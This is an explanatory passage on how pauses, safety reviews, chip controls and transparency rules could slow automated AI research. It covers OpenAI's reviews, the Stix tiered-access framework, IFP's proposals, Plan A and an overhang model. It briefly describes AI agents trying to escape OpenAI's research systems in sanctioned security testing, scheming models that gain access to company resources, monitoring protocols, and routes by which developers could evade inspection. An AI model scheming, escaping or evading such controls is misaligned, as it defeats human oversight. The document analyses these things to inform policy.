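OpenAI resumed training in October under new conditions. These conditions have no end date, so they could slow research more than the pauses did. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company now bars frontier models from the internet during training. Before the restart, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research systems and found previously unknown security flaws, which engineers then fixed. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they found several more flaws.

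Monitoring also uses computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that checking a model's work uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as the work itself. If AI researchers and their monitors share a fixed number of chips, a developer could run about 17 percent fewer AI researchers. If AI did all the research labour, and labour and experiments mattered equally, research would be about 9 percent slower, a loss of about four and a half weeks a year. That is more than twice the length of the August pause. The actual loss in 2026 was probably smaller because people still did much of the work. But OpenAI also monitors training runs in which models use tools, which leaves less computing power for experiments.

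OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company says its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The review before internal use can also slow research, because staff have to wait for it before using a new model for practical work.

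A forecaster should model such a review as a fixed delay for each new model, not as a lower research speed-up. If training a new leading model takes three months, a two-week review adds about 15 percent to each round of the research feedback loop. If AI later shortens training to four weeks, the same review adds 50 percent. OpenAI has not published how long its reviews take, and it could shorten them by having AI do more of the checking. It also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

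## How could internal AI research be limited, and what are the objections?

OpenAI chose its own pauses and reviews, and it can drop them at any time. People who want firmer limits on internal AI research disagree about where to apply them. Some would make developers test a model before staff use it. Others would make them reveal more about their research or share their internal models with rivals, and the most ambitious would control the chips.

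### Tests and access limits inside the company

Stix and colleagues want developers to test a model for scheming before letting their own staff use it. A scheming model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If such a model did AI research, it could gain access to more and more of the company's resources.

Even if a model passed, the developer would limit staff access in tiers, based on how much each person needs the model and perhaps on security clearance. A new team and an oversight board would supervise these decisions and enforce them through technical monitoring and human review. Before internal use, the developer would describe the model's abilities and test results to selected government agencies. Stix and colleagues based the framework partly on rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides.

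The tests would delay each new model by a fixed time, as OpenAI's reviews do, while the tiers would lower the research speed-up. Suppose the newest model makes researchers three times as fast and the previous one 1.8 times as fast. If one researcher in five may use the newest model, the average speed-up is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.04. But one researcher can direct thousands of AI agents, so the tiers would have to limit computing power as well as the number of people with access.

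Stix and colleagues address these recommendations to the companies, which would oversee their own compliance. They also argue that the developer furthest ahead gains most from automating research, so a company in a close race would be grading its own tests when it had the most to lose by failing them. They suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in return for information.

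### Moving resources from research to customers

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down later but did not specify how to use it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, tried to make the request more precise. It proposes that experts set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

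Limiting internal research could shift chips from research to customers, the reverse of what a sales ban would do. If Anthropic had moved a third of its research chips to customers in early 2026, the customers' share of its computing power would have risen from about 34 to 56 percent. If labour and experiments are equally important to research, this would have slowed research by about 18 percent.

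The slowdown might not last, because the developer keeps buying chips. At the 2.6-fold annual growth Kwa assumes, it would have as many research chips as before within about five months. An incentive to move a fixed share of chips therefore delays research only briefly, unless the share rises as the developer grows.

Setting the thresholds would require information that developers mostly keep to themselves. IFP wants them to publish how much better their internal models are than their public ones, how they divide computing power, how much of it goes to experiments that AI designed, and how often people review AI's work. Forecasters need the same figures to estimate the research speed-up. But IFP would leave publication voluntary, and a company has most reason to withhold the figures that show it pulling ahead.

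IFP does want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure of risk management, serious incidents and the documents that define how a model should behave. It supports provisions in several bills before Congress, including the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. IFP also recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could then station staff inside AI companies. Those staff could see changes as they happened instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

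### Sharing internal models with rivals

The employees who signed the letter pointed out that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Another proposal from 2026, internal model transparency, is meant to weaken that pressure. Once a developer let its own staff use a model, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival developers.

Suppose Anthropic has the best model for writing code and tries to use it to overtake Google DeepMind in AI for scientific research. Under the rule, DeepMind could use the same model. If it also had better scientific data, it could build the better science model, and Anthropic would have gained little from automating its research first. Each developer would then have some reason to let the others pay for better research tools.

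A regulator would only have to check whether rivals get the same model as the developer's staff, not whether the model is dangerous. The developer could still try to avoid the rule by offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price. Someone would also have to decide which companies qualify for access.

The proposal's author admits that the rule would probably speed up overall AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. Developers would also keep building better coding models in order to sell them. In a takeoff model, the rule would immediately raise the research speed-up of the lagging companies. Any slowdown would come later and depend on developers deciding to invest less, so it is not a safe assumption in a forecast.

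### Chips and training under Plan A

Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the most detailed design for slowing research while people keep using AI. It is a year-by-year scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

In the scenario summarised in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while customers keep using existing ones. Developers later resume training under a ceiling on AI's abilities. Both countries raise the ceiling together until AI is about as capable as top human experts, then hold it there for several years while researchers work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

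Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the two governments would enforce this:

1. They take joint control of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors can check that each chip goes to a licensed customer.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of them.
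3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules under which any data centre that trains AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database and let someone prove that it runs the code it claims to run. Data centres that only serve customers could keep their work private.

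Developers would also have to publish all their research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could still look for new algorithms, but an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A company that had to publish its discoveries immediately would have less reason to race for them.

In the small model's terms, the governments hold back algorithms and AI's help with research but let physical computing power grow. Forethought calculates from the scenario that the computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The total increase, about 10,000-fold, matches Davidson's best guess for the whole of takeoff. If training runs grew as fast as the stock of chips, more chips could therefore supply all of that increase over ten years without better algorithms.

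Plan A would have nearly the opposite economic effect to a release ban, under which the developer's AI pulls ahead of the public's. In the scenario, AI does about 85 percent of the work in the economy by 2035. That forecast may be much too high, but the reason for the research limits would remain even if AI spread more slowly. Semafor argues that current AI could support years of economic growth even if work on better models stopped now, as long as companies built more data centres.

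### Can outsiders see what happens inside a developer?

Even a willing company is hard to inspect, and an inspector looking for a violation would get less cooperation. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR gathered information from AI companies for a report on risk. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material.

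How much this matters depends on what a rule requires the inspector to find out.

| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before internal use | When staff began using a model, and which version | Call early use a trial, or change the model after the test |
| Sharing with rivals | Whether rivals get the model that staff use | Offer a weaker version |
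| Limit on training | Where the chips are and what they compute | Hide chips |
| Ban on AI in research | What people use the AI's work for | Disguise research as ordinary programming |

Records of computation can help enforce the limit on training. An inspector with a frozen copy of a model and a customer's request could reproduce the model's answer using little data and computing power. A large training run needs at least a million times more data or a million times more computing power. The check could therefore show that a data centre was running a finished model and not training a new one.

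Monitoring chip use could not show what the model was working on, because an agent that writes code for an experiment uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a bank. To enforce a ban on AI in research, somebody would have to examine the work itself, which would be intrusive if the same data centre also served customers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that rapid progress in algorithms would soon make limits on training outdated if they count only computing power. A government would then need continuous information about the research anyway. It would probably be most practical to check chips from outside and have inspectors inside the companies, since each method can catch things the other misses.

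### Would limits also stop safety research?

A ban on internal AI use would also stop researchers from using AI to make AI safer. For example, before OpenAI restarted training in October, its agents helped find flaws in the company's security. If a ban slowed this work as much as it slowed capability research, developers would gain time but make slower progress on safety.

The usual answer is to exempt safety work. IFP would encourage developers to move resources into this work, and Plan A depends on it. In Plan A's scenario, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems spend years on alignment in guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

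An exemption for safety research would be hard to define. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, so a developer could do useful capability work under the exemption without lying about it. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting safety teams use the newest model but requiring a review before anyone applied their results to the next one. This review would add delays to the work the exemption was supposed to protect.

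### What if rivals abroad carry on?

IFP thinks the United States could perhaps enforce limits on its own companies today through the threat of legal action alone. But American companies might then fall behind Chinese ones. This risk is the best argument against a purely national limit on internal research. It applies less to a release delay, which doesn't restrict a developer's research tools.

Plan A proposes an agreement that doesn't rely on trust, since each country can inspect the other's chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might accept because an enforced tie would be better than its current position behind the United States. Critics quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubt that any deal would be acceptable to both countries, because they think China would refuse to stay behind and the United States would refuse to give up its lead. IFP recommends stricter controls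 on chip exports to extend the American lead. That might give the United States more time to deal with risks, but it would make an agreement based on equality harder to reach.

A country could also sign the agreement and cheat. In the discussion below *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team behind the plan estimated that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading developers had before the deal. The team saw around a 10 percent chance that such a project would produce AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become much weaker by then.

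On these figures, politics is a greater danger to the plan than hidden chips. Arms control history offers some support for this. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, though it and its predecessor had together lasted for decades.

### Could better algorithms get around a limit on chips?

Controlling large data centres would achieve little if a few researchers could build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects somebody to find an algorithm efficient enough to make this possible, and thinks Plan A would increase the danger by requiring the algorithm's publication. The commenter would instead restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance.

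Another participant replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know about the algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. One of the plan's defenders added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy might still slow research more than openness does, because researchers build on each other's published work.

How much a cap on computing power would slow algorithmic progress depends on how many chips it takes to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a model in which spending on computing power also produces algorithmic progress. They conclude that METR's time horizon must grow in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in chips would slow the time horizon's growth too. But their model assumes that software alone can't drive an acceleration, and they describe their experimental evidence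 as limited, so their work can't settle whether such an acceleration is possible. The count of past innovations described earlier suggests that caps on computing power would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A defender of Plan A argues that people have long tried to design AI that works more like the brain, without finding a sudden improvement that runs on little computing power. This history suggests that such leaps are rare, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which very capable AI could help search for them.

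### Could a pause make takeoff faster?

As in Gan's model, chips that pile up during a pause speed up research when it resumes. These unused gains are called an overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works out when an overhang could make a pause dangerous.

In this model, AI's capability is the sum

$$\log I + \log H + \log S$$

where $I$ is the money spent on training, $H$ is the computation that a dollar buys and $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms. An explosive stage begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, at which AI can do perhaps 90 percent of cognitive work. If a pause keeps $S$ low, developers have to reach that level with more money or better chips. When they do, more of the possible improvements in algorithms are still waiting for them.

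The speed at the start of the explosive stage is

$$r_I O_I + r_H O_H + r_S\,I^{1/4}\,O_S$$

Each $O$ is an overhang, measured in orders of magnitude, and each $r$ sets how quickly developers use it up. The algorithm term matters most because that overhang is the largest and the quickest to use up.

The factor $I^{1/4}$ represents extra AI researchers. If developers spend 100 times as much on training, they can run ten times as many copies of the trained model on the same computers. Because the copies are all alike, the model's author assumes that ten times as many do only about 3.2 times as much research, which is the fourth root of 100.

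Suppose four orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains would normally remain at the start of the explosive stage, but a pause leaves five. Developers make up the missing order of magnitude by spending ten times as much. The algorithm term then grows by a factor of 5/4 × 10^0.25, or about 2.2.

The author did not simulate a pause directly, but expected it to act like a rapid rise in investment. When investment used up its overhang three times as fast before the explosive stage, the maximum speed rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of extra AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. The large increase therefore comes mainly from the assumption about how much more research the extra AI copies do.

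The author, who spent 33 hours on the post and set some parameters arbitrarily, warns against using the numbers as predictions. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, raising investment gave a trend in the same direction, but the author did not think this was enough to confirm the result.

Several changes would weaken or reverse it:

- If developers would have spent the maximum on training anyway, a pause can't make them spend more.
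- If AI researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments, extra copies add little. In the worked example, the factor of 2.2 would fall to 1.25 if they added nothing.
- If a law also limits chips, developers can't use hardware to make up for the missing algorithms.
- If human researchers keep improving algorithms, as they could under a ban on internal use alone, a smaller overhang builds up.
- If people use the extra time to make AI safer, they may cope better with a faster final stage. The model has no variable for this.

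Plan A meets most of the conditions for backfiring, because its governments deliberately hold back algorithms while adding chips. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes the explosive stage about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, that stage would be about 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030. If it broke down in 2040, the stage would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress could take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also use all the published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

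The size of the effect again depends on how much computing power matters to research. The estimate of five implies an exponent of 0.7, which is also Kwa's middle value. If labour and experiments mattered equally, the exponent would be 0.5 and the factor in 2040 would be 100 instead of 600, but a year's progress would still take only about four days.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's chips. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them an encrypted signal. If one country broke the agreement, the other could shut down or destroy the violator's data centres.

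Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. The government would have to detect the violation almost immediately and then start an exchange in which both sides lost their data centres, along with the factories and robots that could replace them. If the president hesitated for even a few days, it might be too late.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite approach, which is to stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. This avoids a large overhang of computing power. Governments could add chips later if necessary, but they would struggle to get rid of chips that people already depended on. But new algorithms can leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read, while larger versions of today's models would probably be easier to check.

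The choice also depends on how dangerous takeoff would be without any agreement. If takeoff would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it faster after the agreement breaks down adds little risk. If a chip shortage would have kept takeoff slow and fairly safe, the extra chips could create the danger the plan was supposed to prevent.

### Why restrict deployment at all?

Many harms happen only when people use AI. A faulty medical system injures patients after a hospital starts using it, and requiring doctors to supervise it protects those patients even if research never slows down. Liability gives the developer or the hospital a reason to fix the fault.

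If AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear, as in Chen's model, slower adoption also gives them time to retrain and gives governments time to change taxes and benefits. Safety tests before release can keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. IFP reports that current models can design working viral genomes and answer questions about laboratory problems significantly better than human virologists.

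Limits on internal research would do little to stop existing models from giving bad medical advice or replacing workers. Under Plan A's pause, companies could keep selling those models as long as they didn't train new ones.

Unlike limits on research, deployment rules can widen the gap between internal and public AI. IFP warns that a growing gap could give one company a great deal of economic power or an advantage in cyberattacks. The size of the gap depends heavily on the length of the delay. At the end of takeoff in the small model, internal AI would have only 1.4 times the effective compute of public AI with a one-month safety test, compared with 27 times with a one-year wait.
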